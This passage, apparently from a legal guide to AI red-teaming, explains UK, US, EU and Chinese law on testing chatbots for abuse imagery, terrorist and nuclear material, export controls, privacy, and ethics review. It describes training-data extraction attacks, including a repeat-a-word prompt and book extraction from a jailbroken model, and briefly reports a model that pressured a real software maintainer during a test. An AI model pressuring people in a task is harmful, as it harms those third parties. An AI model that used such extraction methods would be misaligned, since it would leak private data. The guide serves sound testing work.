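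British law is stricter than US law about fictional children. The Protection of Children Act 1978 covers "pseudo-photographs", images that appear to be photographs, and prosecutors do not have to show that the child exists or that the image is obscene. Making one carries up to ten years in prison. A separate offence covers possession of non-photographic images such as cartoons. *Why A US Ruling On AI Child Abuse Images Would Not Survive* (Gullon-Scott, 2026) explores this divide from the point of view of forensic investigators.

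The 1978 Act has a defence for someone who needed to make an image to prevent, detect or investigate crime. A developer could try to rely on it, but a jury would decide afterwards whether making the image had been necessary. This may be why official descriptions of the law differ. The UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025) says developers "can't carry out safety testing", while its *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) says companies are legally blocked or face "significant legal risk".

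Parliament responded by letting ministers approve testers in advance. Section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) lets the Secretary of State make regulations that give authorised people a defence while they test whether a technology was made to create prohibited material or could be used to create it. The government has named as likely candidates AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation, which finds and removes abuse images online. The government could also authorise its own officials.

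The defence can extend beyond images of children. Section 112 lists the offences it may cover, including extreme pornography, sexual deepfakes of adults, and manuals on abusing children. The list does not include terrorism, computer misuse or data protection offences, so an authorised tester would still need to comply with those laws. A British authorisation also would not protect a tester from US law if the images reached a server in Virginia.

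The Act leaves the conditions to the regulations and to ministers. They may charge fees and change, suspend or withdraw an authorisation. The government promised to set up a group of experts to help design safeguards against leaks and protect the wellbeing of researchers, who may have to look at disturbing pictures.

Section 111 came into force on 29 June 2026, but only as a power to make regulations. A tester has no defence until ministers write the regulations, both Houses of Parliament approve them and the minister authorises that tester. Ministers do not appear to have made any regulations by early December 2026. An institution should treat the defence as unavailable until it can read the regulations and has its own authorisation in writing.

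The Act will also create an offence of making, adapting, possessing or supplying an AI model for creating child abuse images, with up to five years in prison. The offence was still marked as not yet in force in the official text in August 2026. It targets models that someone has optimised for abuse, according to the UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) factsheet. But if safety researchers stripped a model's safeguards to learn whether it makes abuse images, a prosecutor could argue that they had "adapted" it for that use. If a company commits the offence, a director or manager who consented to it is also guilty, which could include the person who signed off the test.

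### Other countries

A 2011 EU directive requires member states to criminalise producing and possessing child sexual abuse images "without right", including realistic images of children who do not exist. According to its preamble, this wording lets states provide a defence for material with a medical, scientific or similar purpose. The directive does not itself give testers that defence, so a developer in Dublin or Paris has it only if Irish or French law provides it. The EU has been negotiating a replacement directive that deals with AI directly, and its status needs checking before any test.

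In Canada and Australia, the definitions of this material include some written descriptions, so a tester there may commit an offence even if they study only a chatbot's text.

### For and against an exemption

The argument for an exemption is that the people most able to fix a model cannot lawfully test whether it can produce abuse material, while offenders test it all the time. The Internet Watch Foundation acted on 426 reports of AI-generated abuse material between January and October 2025, up from 199 in the same months of 2024, according to figures published with the British proposal. The number of images and videos fell from 6,459 to 5,560 between the two periods, but the number in the most severe category rose from 2,621 to 3,086.

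According to Newser's summary of her article, Pfefferkorn compares the situation to cybersecurity, where the Justice Department protected good-faith researchers only after Russian hackers had done great damage. The comparison supports acting early, but a security researcher can find a flaw without creating anything that harms a third party, whereas a successful test here creates the illegal image, sometimes with a real child's face.

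A false claim to be testing is therefore more dangerous here than with ordinary jailbreaks, because it could shield a collector of abuse images. Even honest testers could build up a store of images that a thief or a dishonest employee might leak. The British government is also concerned that an authorised tester might seriously breach the safety conditions, and it took the power to create an offence for that. The maximum penalty would be a fine, much lighter than the ten years in prison for making an image. The regulations will determine whether a tester who breaks the conditions also loses the defence and so risks the prison sentence.

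Authorising named testers beforehand is a better safeguard against impostors than a defence that anyone can raise at trial. However, a minister then chooses who may test, and a small developer or a university may wait a long time for approval or never get it. Scottish parliamentarians questioned how much power this gives the UK government. The Scottish Parliament's *Third supplementary Legislative Consent Memorandum for the Crime and Policing Bill* (2026) records the UK government's reply that separate regimes could set different criteria and leave testers unsure of the law. The Scottish Government agreed, adding that a separate Scottish power could delay the approval of organisations based in Scotland.

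An exemption would help most with commercial products and least with models that offenders run themselves. Pfefferkorn's paper on computer-generated abuse images notes that people can now make realistic explicit pictures on consumer hardware. The AI Security Institute expects offenders to keep misusing downloadable models, and concludes that checks on base models before release cannot fully prevent misuse. Other measures are therefore needed too, but this is a poor reason to keep testing illegal, because tens of millions of people use the commercial products every day.

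Some campaigners want testing to be compulsory, but the Act only lets ministers permit it. When asked in Parliament about compulsory testing in February 2026, the technology minister Kanishka Narayan said that "no option is off the table" (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

### Terrorist material

Section 58 of the UK's Terrorism Act 2000 makes it an offence to record or possess information "of a kind likely to be useful" to someone committing or preparing an act of terrorism, or to view it online. The maximum sentence is 15 years. The prosecution need not prove a terrorist purpose, so a tester who gets a chatbot to write a usable bomb-making guide, and saves it in the test log, is within the wording of the offence. The House of Lords narrowed the offence in 2009 by holding that the information must, by its nature, call for an explanation, which excludes a train timetable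 even though a terrorist might use one.

The tester's defence is reasonable excuse. Since 2019 the statute has listed academic research and journalism as reasonable excuses. The list doesn't mention commercial safety testing, but it is not exhaustive, and a test meant to stop a chatbot from helping terrorists seems a strong example. Once the defendant produces enough evidence to raise the defence, the prosecution must disprove it beyond reasonable doubt.

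A test plan written and approved in advance is the best evidence of such an excuse. It should explain why the institution needs the material, who will read it and when someone will delete it. An employee who takes the file home, or keeps it after the project ends, may no longer have an excuse. Sending it to others is riskier, because the Terrorism Act 2006 has a separate offence of disseminating terrorist publications, which a person can commit recklessly.

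American law is much more permissive. Possessing a bomb-making manual is generally lawful, and teaching someone to make explosives is a crime under the main federal offence only if the teacher intends the lesson to be used in a violent crime or knows that the recipient plans to use it that way. Offences under the EU's 2017 directive on terrorism also depend on purpose, and its preamble excludes collecting material for research from "receiving training for terrorism". A team with offices in New York and London should therefore store its outputs in New York and send London a description of the results.

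### Restricted nuclear information

Under the US Atomic Energy Act of 1954, information about designing, making or using nuclear weapons, or about producing the material for them, is "Restricted Data" until the government declassifies it. Lawyers call such information "born secret" because, unlike most secrets, it doesn't need an official to classify it. The definition applies regardless of who wrote the information, so it could in principle include a design that a chatbot worked out from public physics.

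Just seeing such an answer is unlikely to be a crime. The main offence is passing on Restricted Data. The maximum sentence is life in prison if the person intends to injure the United States or help a foreign country, and ten years if they have reason to believe that it will have that effect. The government can also ask a court to stop publication. It did so in 1979, and a judge barred *The Progressive* magazine from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb that its author had written from unclassified sources. The government dropped the case after other publications carried similar material, so no higher court has ruled on whether the born-secret rule is constitutional.

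Private testing also has a practical problem because nobody without clearance can tell whether the chatbot's answer is right. A physicist with clearance could tell, but confirming that a detail is correct may itself disclose a secret. Reviewers should refuse any plan in which staff without clearance try to get weapon designs from the chatbot and check them.

In Britain, it is an offence to disclose information that might prejudice the security of nuclear sites or material, if the person intends to prejudice that security or is reckless about whether they do. EU member states apply their own secrecy laws.

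### Export controls and the test team

Export control law covers technical knowledge as well as goods. Two sets of US rules matter most. The Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations (EAR) control technology with both civilian and military uses, including some know-how about dangerous pathogens and chemicals. The State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) control technical data about weapons. Under both, showing controlled information to a foreign national inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country. US permanent residents and recognised refugees do not count as foreign nationals for this purpose.

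Suppose a tester in Boston was born in Iran and is now a citizen only of France. Under the EAR, showing her a controlled document is an export to France, because only her most recent citizenship or permanent residence counts. Under ITAR, every citizenship she has held counts, so showing her the document is also an export to Iran, and the government would almost certainly refuse a licence.

Published information is generally exempt from both sets of rules, so most chatbot answers fall outside them. It is less clear whether the exemption applies when a model combines scattered public facts into a working procedure that nobody has published. The marking guide may be a bigger risk than the answers, because an expert who writes one for a dangerous subject often includes the correct solution, with details that appear in no textbook. Reviewers should have an export specialist classify the questions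 and marking guide before anyone shares them. They should also find out where the log is stored and who can open it, because a colleague who reads it from an office abroad may also be receiving an export.

An employer can limit access to the specific controlled files or apply for a licence. It should not hire only US citizens, because American law also forbids citizenship discrimination.

EU and British export controls focus on information that leaves the territory, including by email or through access to a shared server. Neither the EU nor Britain has a general equivalent of the American rule that sharing controlled information with a foreign colleague in the same room can count as an export.

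### Lawful substitutes

The Tech Coalition's *How Red Teaming Can Help Reduce Child Safety Risks in Generative AI*, written for technology companies, calls for tests that reflect how offenders behave "while remaining within applicable legal boundaries". These aims conflict because the most realistic test is illegal, and every lawful substitute is less realistic.

An institution can test a related ability that is lawful. For an image generator, it can check whether the model makes sexual images of adults, where local law allows that. For a weapons subject, it can ask about harmless chemistry or biology that needs similar skills. A model that does poorly on these tests probably lacks the dangerous ability too. A model that does well may have it, but the result doesn't show whether the safeguards would stop a determined offender.

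A developer can also test its filters with the image generator disconnected, so that the filters allow or block each request but no image is produced. This measures how often the filters recognise a forbidden request, but not what the model would draw when they miss one. In countries where written descriptions are illegal, the developer needs legal advice even about the requests.

The Internet Watch Foundation and its American counterpart hold digital fingerprints of known abuse images, which a developer can compare with its training data without looking at any pictures. The comparison cannot find an image that nobody has reported. Thorn (2025), a child protection charity, has written a safety protocol with the AI Security Institute that covers training, release, hosting and moderation. Following the protocol lowers the risk at each stage but doesn't measure how often a particular model fails.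 If Britain begins to authorise testers, they will be able to measure that directly. A developer that is not itself authorised may receive only a summary, since the tester could not lawfully send it the images.

For nuclear weapons, the realistic option is to work with the government. Anthropic has done this since 2024 with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the US Energy Department responsible for the country's nuclear weapons. Officials with clearance tested its models, and the agency and Anthropic later built an automated filter for dangerous nuclear conversations. This gives the developer a judgement from people who know the right answers, but it may not learn which answers worried them, which makes the fault harder to fix. Outside researchers cannot check the result, and findings about the versions tested may not hold for the next one.

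## What does privacy law require for prompts, outputs and logs?

Almost all red-team tests handle personal data, if only the testers' names. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. It regulates "processing", which includes collecting, reading, storing and deleting. A tester who saves a chatbot's answer about a real person is therefore processing that person's data, even if the answer is false. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, accepts in its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) that personal data drawn from a model may be inaccurate.

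### Where the data comes from

A test of the bank's chatbot could involve personal data from five sources:

| Source | Example | What the reviewers should settle |
|---|---|---|
| Seeded records | Invented customers in the test copy | Whether any invented phone or account number belongs to a real person |
| Real conversations | Last year's customer chats, replayed as prompts | Whether the testers need them at all |
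| Training data | A stranger's address that the model memorised | Who may see it, and when software masks it |
| Data an agent gathers | An inbox or database that the agent opens | Which sources it may open, and what makes it stop |
| The testers | Logins, working hours and prompts under a person's name | Who can link a prompt to a tester |

All five can end up in the test log, and copies spread from there into screenshots, bug reports and backups. The model developer may also keep the prompts to watch for abuse, so a copy could remain on its servers after the bank deletes its own log. Giving each tester a number and keeping the list of names separately addresses most of the concern in the last row.

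### Controllers and processors

Under the GDPR, a controller decides why and how to process personal data, and a processor handles the data on the controller's behalf under a written contract. The EDPB advises organisations to settle these roles before processing starts.

The bank is the controller for a test it commissions. An outside evaluator that follows the bank's plan is the bank's processor. If the evaluator also keeps the outputs for its own research, it becomes a controller for that research and needs its own legal justification. The model developer can be the bank's processor when it answers prompts and a controller when it stores them for its own purposes. Two organisations that design a test together may be joint controllers. An uninvited academic, or the university, is normally a controller because nobody else chose the purpose.

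Because an agent cannot be a controller, the institution that ran it will probably be responsible if it copies a customer list from a stranger's server, even though the institution never planned to collect that data. The institution will struggle to justify keeping more than it needs to identify the owner and explain what happened. The plan should therefore tell staff to secure the data without reading it and to delete it once they no longer need it for those purposes.

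### When a model itself contains personal data

In July 2024, Hamburg's data protection authority argued that language models store no personal data, since they hold numbers describing patterns among word fragments and no records about people. The EDPB took a different view in an opinion that December, explaining that personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and that information can relate to a person however it is encoded.

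Under the opinion, a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if, for every person in the training data, the likelihood that someone could extract their data directly from the model is insignificant. The likelihood that a query would produce that data, deliberately or by accident, must also be insignificant. Regulators should consider every means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, taking account of cost, time and available technology. A model built to imitate one person's voice can't be anonymous, because its purpose is to provide that person's data.

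This makes red-teaming results evidence in a legal argument. The EDPB tells regulators to examine the scope, frequency, quantity and quality of a developer's tests, including tests for membership inference (working out whether a record was in the training data) and regurgitation (repeating training data). It also tells them to look for records of who tested the model, when, how and with what results. Passing a test is evidence of resistance only to the attacks in that test. A single confirmed extraction of a private person's details is much stronger evidence that the model fails the standard, because the standard protects every individual.

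If a model is not anonymous, someone who downloads its weights for a test is probably storing personal data, and sending the weights to a laboratory abroad may count as a transfer. Under the opinion, a deployer should also make an appropriate check on whether the developer trained the model unlawfully, for example by looking for rulings against it. Regulators should take "utmost account" of the opinion, but it does not bind courts.

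### What extraction studies have found

One study the EDPB cites is *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021), by Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues. They generated 600,000 passages from GPT-2, a publicly released OpenAI model, using three methods of prompting and sampling. They ranked the passages with six measures designed to pick out memorised text, and selected 1,800. Web searches, followed by checks against the training data with OpenAI's help, confirmed that the model had memorised 604 of them. Of these, 46 named individuals outside news reports, and another 32 gave contact details, half for private people and half for businesses.

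GPT-2 was small by today's standards and had no safety training, so its leak rate is weak evidence of how often a current chatbot leaks. But ChatGPT, which had safety training, also leaked training data. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues asked it to repeat a single word forever. It eventually stopped repeating the word and sometimes produced training data instead. For about $200 they recovered more than 10,000 distinct memorised passages, and 16.9 per cent of the outputs they tested contained memorised personal information.

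Newer work has concentrated on books. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) reports recovering 76.8 per cent of the first Harry Potter novel from Gemini 2.5 Pro without a jailbreak, 95.8 per cent from a jailbroken Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and only 4 per cent from GPT-4.1. These figures do not predict how often a model leaks addresses, because a famous novel appears many times in training data and one person's address may appear only once. They do show that a model's refusal to recite a text is weak evidence that it never memorised it.

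A test result can also go out of date when the developer retrains the model. *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information in Language Model Training* (Borkar et al., 2025) found that removing some people's details from the training data caused the model to memorise other people's. A developer that deletes one person's record and retrains should therefore test the new version for leaks of other people's details.

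### A lawful basis for one extraction test

Under the GDPR, every use of personal data needs one of six lawful bases. Consent is rarely practical for an extraction test, because the bank cannot know in advance whose details will appear. A developer subject to Article 55 of the AI Act could try to rely on its legal obligation to test, but only for personal data it must use to comply. Most private organisations will rely on legitimate interests. Public authorities cannot use that basis for their official tasks, so a government evaluator needs a legal mandate instead.

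Suppose the bank has trained its chatbot further on 200,000 past customer chats and wants to know whether customers could extract them. The testers plan to select 2,000 of those chats at random, give the chatbot the first half of each, and compare its continuation with the real second half. They will do the same with 2,000 similar chats that the bank left out of the training. If the chatbot reproduces the real second half more often for the first group, it has memorized some of the training chats and is not just predicting likely text. The EDPB sets out three steps for deciding whether legitimate interests can justify this test.

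The interest must be lawful, precisely stated and real. "Improving AI safety" is too vague, but "preventing this chatbot from showing one customer's chat to another after its launch in March" is specific and close to the EDPB's example of improving threat detection in an information system.

The processing must also be necessary, meaning that it will achieve its purpose and that no less intrusive method would do so as well. Invented chats cannot reveal whether the finished model memorised real ones. The bank could have planted invented chats before training and looked for them afterwards, and it should do this for the next version.

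Necessity also limits the size of the sample. If a random sample of *n* chats contains no leaks, the true rate is below about 3/*n*, with 95 per cent confidence. If the bank finds no leaks in 300 chats, the rate could still be as high as 1 per cent, or 2,000 leaking chats out of 200,000. Checking 2,000 chats and finding none would lower that limit to 0.15 per cent, or 300 chats. The bank can defend the larger sample if the lower limit would change what it does. If a limit of 1 per cent would satisfy it, the GDPR's rule on data minimisation favours sampling only 300 chats.

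Finally, the bank must weigh its interest against its customers' interests. The opinion warns that using financial data can have a serious impact on people. But the customers benefit from the test, dealt with the bank directly, and would probably expect it to check for leaks, especially if its privacy notice mentions security testing. The bank can reduce the impact by having software compare the texts on its own machines, so that staff see only scores and a few masked examples. Measures that the GDPR already requires, such as basic security, do not count as extra protection.

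The reviewers could allow this test. They should refuse a version in which testers type in customers' names and read the outputs, since the automatic comparison is less intrusive and gives a better measurement. Customers also keep the right to object, so the bank needs a way to exclude a customer's chats.

### Health, religion and other special categories

Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits processing special categories of data, which include data about health, ethnic origin, religion, political opinions and sexual orientation, unless one of the article's exceptions applies. Legitimate interests are not enough without such an exception, and there is no general one for security testing.

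Bank chats contain more sensitive data than the reviewers might expect. For example, a customer may explain that chemotherapy caused a missed payment. The EDPB cites a 2023 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice on data that is collected together and cannot be separated at the time of collection. If such a set contains even one sensitive item and no exception applies, the prohibition on processing sensitive data covers the whole set.

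The bank should therefore screen out chats with sensitive details before it draws either sample. The leak rate will then describe only the chats that remain. The chatbot may still produce a sensitive detail from another source, so the software should mask such details before saving the output. Some sensitive details may still get through, so the bank needs legal advice on which exception covers them.

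### What the AI Act permits for bias tests

A test for discrimination may need special-category data, for example to check whether a chatbot treats members of one ethnic group worse than others. Article 4a of the AI Act, which the 2026 amendments introduced, permits this within limits. The amendments entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The Act already let providers of high-risk systems use such data to detect and correct bias. The amendments extended this to deployers of those systems, and to providers and deployers of other systems and models. In recital 9, the European Union justifies the extension as a matter of substantial public interest, which connects it to one of the exceptions in Article 9 of the GDPR.

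*Processing of special categories of personal data for bias detection and correction*, as published on ai-act-law.eu, allows such processing only if it is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, cannot serve the purpose. The organisation must limit reuse, pseudonymise the data (replace names and other identifiers with codes), control and document access, and record why it needed the data. It must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. No other party may receive or access the data.

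That last condition complicates contracted evaluations, because an evaluator appears to count as another party even if it is the bank's processor and works on the bank's computers. Under a cautious arrangement, the evaluator writes the test, the bank's own staff run it, and the evaluator receives only totals for each group.

Article 4a does not cover an extraction test, a jailbreak or an attempt to make an agent steal a file, because none of these detects or corrects bias. It also does not cover uninvited testers, who are neither the provider nor the deployer. It may not cover even a simple bias test, because the bank does not need real customers' ethnicity if invented customers with different names would expose the chatbot's unequal treatment.

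Under Article 2(8), which appears in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Act does not apply to testing before a system reaches the market, except testing in real-world conditions. Read literally, this might deny developers Article 4a's permission just when they want to use it. Recital 9 supports the opposite result for high-risk systems, whose providers may use the permission while they prepare to comply. The position is less clear for other models. Either way, the GDPR applies to tests before and after release.

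### What the Digital Omnibus has not changed

The changes to the AI Act were one half of the Digital Omnibus, a package that the European Commission proposed in November 2025. The other half would amend the GDPR and is not law. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) reports that the member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026. This did not change the GDPR, although noyb's *AI* (2026) describes the states as having "passed" a change to it. *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, after which Parliament and the member states must agree a text with the Commission's help.

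The Council's text would state that organisations may rely on legitimate interests to develop and operate AI. The Commission's version refers to training, testing and validation, according to Loyens & Loeff's *The Digital Omnibus*. Both versions would make the bank's argument easier, but the Council's would keep the balancing test and the right to object. The Council already deleted the proposal once, in a May 2026 draft, according to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026).

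The Council would also allow special-category data that incidentally ends up in training data. A company that found such data would have to delete it or, if that was technically impossible, keep it out of the model's outputs and away from third parties. If this became law, a company would have this duty when its red team found a health record in a model's answers.

The definition of personal data is the most contested part of the Digital Omnibus. The Commission proposed that pseudonymised data should not count as personal for a holder who is not reasonably likely to identify anyone. Taylor Wessing's *The EC's Digital Omnibus proposal* (2025) connects this to *EDPS v SRB*, a 2025 ruling by the Court of Justice. White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the Council kept the existing definition, but Cornelißen points out that a new article on pseudonymisation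 restores part of the Commission's proposal. Processors would always remain under the GDPR. A contracted evaluator that receives pseudonymised chats should not expect either text to exempt it from the regulation.

### Impact assessment, transfers and retention

The GDPR requires a data protection impact assessment when processing is likely to create a high risk for people. The assessment describes the processing, explains why it is necessary, and sets out the risks and the measures against them. The bank should do one for its extraction test, which uses new technology and the financial data of thousands of customers. If a high risk remains after the safeguards, the bank must consult its regulator, which can take up to 14 weeks to reply. A low-risk test with invented customers may not need an assessment, but the EDPB wants regulators to look for a record of the decision not to do one, too.

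Personal data may leave the EU only on certain legal grounds. If the bank is in Dublin and an evaluator opens the log from Boston, that is a transfer even though the file stays on an Irish server. Each prompt containing customer data that the chatbot sends to a model in the United States is also a transfer. A transfer is simplest when the European Commission has recognised the destination's data protection as adequate, as it has for the UK and for American companies that join the EU-US Data Privacy Framework. Other transfers usually need the Commission's standard contractual clauses and an assessment of the destination's law. A court rejected a challenge to the framework in September 2025, but the claimant appealed, so reviewers should confirm that it still stands. Sending the evaluator a table of leak rates without any personal data avoids the transfer rules.

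The GDPR sets no retention period in days. An organisation may keep personal data for as long as its purpose requires, and that period will differ between parts of a single log. The bank might delete raw outputs once its engineers have reproduced and fixed each leak, but keep masked examples and scores to compare with the next version. Litigation or a regulator's request can require it to keep some of the log for longer.

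### The UK, the United States and China

The UK has its own version of the GDPR, so most of the bank's analysis carries over, but Article 4a doesn't apply there. For bias tests, the Data Protection Act 2018 has a condition for monitoring equal treatment between groups, which covers data on ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation. The Act also makes it an offence to re-identify data without the consent of the organisation that de-identified it. A tester who works out which customer wrote a masked chat could commit this offence. People who test whether de-identification works have a defence if they reasonably believe the test is in the public interest, intend no harm, and notify the regulator or the controller, within 72 hours where feasible.

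The United States has no general federal privacy law. About 20 states have broad privacy statutes, most of which exempt financial data that federal banking law already protects. California's statute is unusual in covering employees, so it also covers testers' names in a log. Since January 2025, it has also specified that personal information can exist in AI systems capable of outputting it. The European Data Protection Board's position is close to this, but it requires a case-by-case assessment.

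For a hospital's chatbot, the main federal law is the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA). An outside evaluator that handles identifiable patient records for the hospital must sign a "business associate" agreement. The hospital can avoid this requirement by removing 18 listed kinds of identifier from the records, or by having an expert determine that the risk of identification is very small.

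Wiretap law affects tests that monitor live conversations. Under federal law, one party's consent is generally enough, so testers may record their own chats. California generally requires everyone's consent and lets people sue for $5,000 per violation. In *Ambriz v. Google* (2025), a federal judge allowed a claim to proceed because Google allegedly could use callers' conversations with its clients for its own purposes. An evaluator that monitors real customers as they type could face the same argument. The bank can give the evaluator stored or invented chats, or get customers' consent before the chat begins.

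China's Personal Information Protection Law changes the plan most, because it has no legitimate-interests basis. The bank would need a customer's consent for the extraction test unless a narrower ground applied, such as a legal duty. Financial account details and all data about children under 14 count as sensitive, which triggers stricter rules and an impact assessment that the bank must keep for at least three years. Sending the data abroad requires separate consent if the bank relies on consent, and may also require a standard contract or a government security assessment, depending on the volume and sensitivity of the data. For a test in Shanghai, the sensible default is therefore to use invented customers and keep any real data in China.

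### Synthetic, masked or real data?

| Test data | What it protects | What it may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Invented by hand or by simple rules | Real customers, provided no invented detail matches one | Spelling mistakes, mixed languages and odd requests that real people produce |
| Synthetic, from a model trained on real records | Most direct links to customers | Rare cases, and the generating model may copy a real record |
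| Invented records planted before training | Real customers, while still measuring memorisation | Leaks of real records that appear more often or look different |
| Masked real chats | Names, account numbers and other obvious identifiers | Failures that depend on the hidden details |
| Real chats | Nobody, without further safeguards | The least, although old chats may not resemble future attacks |

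Masking protects customers less than it appears to. Staab, Vero and colleagues, in *Beyond Memorization* (2024), asked language models to infer traits such as location, income and sex from the comments of 520 real Reddit users. The best model's first guess was right about 85 per cent of the time, and a standard anonymisation tool offered little protection. A chat with the names removed may still identify a customer, for example by describing her as the only vet in a small town. The bank should treat masked chats as personal data unless it has tried to identify the customers and failed.

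Invented customers are good enough for most of the bank's tests. For example, a tester can use two invented accounts to check whether one account holder can open another's file. Real chats justify the legal work when the test is about those chats, such as whether the model memorised them, or when tests with invented chats have missed a failure that customers later reported. Even then, testers can develop and debug the attack on invented data, then run it once on the real chats.

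## When does a test need research ethics approval?

Research ethics review protects people whom a study observes, deceives or experiments on, even if the study collects no data that identifies them, whereas privacy law protects the people in the bank's records. An institutional review board (IRB) does this review in the United States, and a research ethics committee usually does it in Europe. Most red-team tests don't need this review because they study software. The difficult cases are tests that also study people, or that reach people who don't know a test is under way.

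### Research and human subjects under the Common Rule

The Common Rule is the main US regulation on research with human subjects. The Department of Health and Human Services published it in 1991, and Health Information & the Law's *Complete Overview of Regulations* lists the other federal departments and agencies that adopted it. The rule applies only if an activity is research and involves human subjects.

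The Code of Federal Regulations' *Definitions* (2014) describes research as a systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge". The definition includes "testing and evaluation", so a red team cannot avoid the rule by calling its work a test. Whether the work counts as research depends on its purpose. A laboratory that compares 20 models to learn which safety training works is trying to produce general knowledge, while a bank that wants to repair its own chatbot is not. Each ethics board decides for itself what "generalizable" means, according to *Key Definitions*, a guide from the University of Texas at Tyler. A plan to publish strongly suggests that the work is research but does not prove it.

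A human subject is a living person about whom a researcher obtains information by interacting or intervening with them, or whose identifiable private information the researcher uses. Most red-teaming falls outside this definition because someone who types attacks into a chatbot produces information about the chatbot, not about themselves. If a researcher then analyses how that person thinks up attacks, the person becomes a subject.

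Some research with human subjects is exempt from most of the rule. One exemption covers many surveys and interviews. Another covers "benign behavioural interventions" with adults who agree beforehand. These are brief, harmless tasks that the researcher has no reason to think participants will find offensive or embarrassing. Federal guidance advises against letting researchers declare their own projects exempt, so universities normally have the IRB's office confirm the exemption.

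The Common Rule covers research that a participating federal agency conducts or supports. It generally doesn't apply to private companies that fund their own research, although the Food and Drug Administration has similar rules for the products it regulates. Maryland applies the federal standards to all human-subjects research in the state, regardless of who funds it. Many universities' own policies also require review of privately funded studies. A persuasion experiment could therefore need a review board's approval at a university but no approval at a start-up in the same city.

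### British and European practice

The UK has no general law like the Common Rule for non-medical research. Universities require review through their own policies, and public funders make it a condition of their grants. University committees usually expect to review any project with human participants or personal data, and many also consider risks to the researchers and to society. A British academic may therefore have to submit an agent test that an American IRB would decline to consider.

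EU law requires ethics review for clinical trials but leaves most other research to the member states, whose rules differ widely. Swedish law requires approval from a state authority for research that uses a method intended to affect someone physically or psychologically. This would probably cover a persuasion experiment. In other countries, a computer scientist may have no ethics committee to ask. IEEE S&P (2021), a leading computer security conference, acknowledges that an ethics board's decision is not always required or even available outside the United States. Applicants to Horizon Europe, the EU's research funding programme, must also complete an ethics self-assessment, which includes questions about AI.

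### Four tests

| Test | Research? | Human subjects? | Review needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank staff probe the chatbot for quality control | No, if the results serve only that product | No | No ethics board |
| Recruited volunteers attack a model while researchers study their strategies | Yes | Yes | Ethics board, which may find the study exempt |
| Researchers measure whether a model changes people's opinions | Yes | Yes | Ethics board, with close scrutiny if the study hides the AI |
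| An agent with internet access may contact strangers | Depends on the purpose | Only if researchers study the strangers or their replies | A check on harm to third parties in every case, and an ethics board if people are studied |

These answers assume that the Common Rule or an equivalent university policy applies. A company covered by neither should still get an independent review of the second and third tests, because the risks to participants do not depend on who funds the testing.

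The bank's test could need research ethics approval if a manager decided to publish a comparison of how different employees attack the chatbot, because those employees would become research subjects. They might find it hard to refuse a request from their employer. The bank's obligations to them as workers are a separate question.

The exemption for volunteers depends partly on what they will see. Asking people to trick a model into giving bad tax advice is probably benign, but asking them to draw out violent sexual stories is not. Organisers of a public red-teaming event also need to decide what to record. Participants are probably not research subjects if the organisers analyse only the model's failures, but they probably are if the organisers also collect each person's age, job and method of attack.

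Classifying the agent test as "not human-subjects research" does not rule out harm to people. An agent that emails a hundred strangers can frighten or mislead them even if the researchers are interested only in the agent. The AI Security Institute's incident in July 2026, in which a model pressured a real software maintainer, was an accident of this kind. Reviewers can ask the researchers to use mock websites and have colleagues play the strangers. If the researchers want to study real people's replies, they need the ethics board's approval first.

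### The University of Minnesota and Linux

In August 2020, Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu of the University of Minnesota studied whether an attacker could get a security flaw into an open-source project by hiding it in a minor fix. They sent patches (proposed changes to code) from anonymous Gmail accounts to the maintainers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. Three of the patches were deliberately flawed. The maintainers accepted none of them, though not necessarily because they had spotted the flaws.

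IEEE S&P accepted the paper with very positive reviews. One reviewer briefly mentioned a possible ethical concern, but nobody pursued it. In November 2020 the authors posted their abstract on Twitter, and people objected that the maintainers had been unwitting research subjects. The conference then asked the authors to consult their university's IRB, which they had not done before the experiment. According to TechRadar's *Linux Foundation demands action from university found meddling with kernel*, they had not considered the experiment human research. The IRB agreed and so had no jurisdiction, and the conference kept the paper.

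The dispute resumed in April 2021, when the same group sent Linux some poor patches from an unrelated project. The kernel's maintainers banned the university from contributing. Tom's Hardware's *The Linux Foundation Has a Few Demands for Banned University* reported that the Linux Foundation, which supports the kernel's development, demanded that future IRB reviews normally ensure that people in experiments have consented.

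The conference's full program committee then examined the study and the IRB's documents. It concluded that the researchers had told the board too little about the experiment, deceived the maintainers, failed to debrief them and risked putting bugs into critical software. The committee also judged the study against the Menlo Report, a 2012 set of US ethical principles for computing research, and found two breaches. The researchers had violated the autonomy of people affected by the work, and they could have learned as much or more from a simulated project with much less potential for harm. The committee also found that the experiments did not convincingly support the paper's main claims.

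The authors withdrew the paper before a planned vote on retracting it. On 9 May 2021, the University of Minnesota's *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021) apologised for an "inappropriately designed" project and the extra work it had caused. A reader commenting on LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021) noted that the Linux Foundation's advisory board had thanked 85 developers for re-checking the university's earlier patches.

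The program committee never agreed on whether the maintainers were human subjects. The IRB could say that the researchers were studying a process for checking code, but that process consisted of people reading the patches and replying to them. The stronger view is therefore that the researchers obtained information about those people by interacting with them. The IRB decided only whether it had jurisdiction, but the conference had treated that decision as a judgment about ethics.

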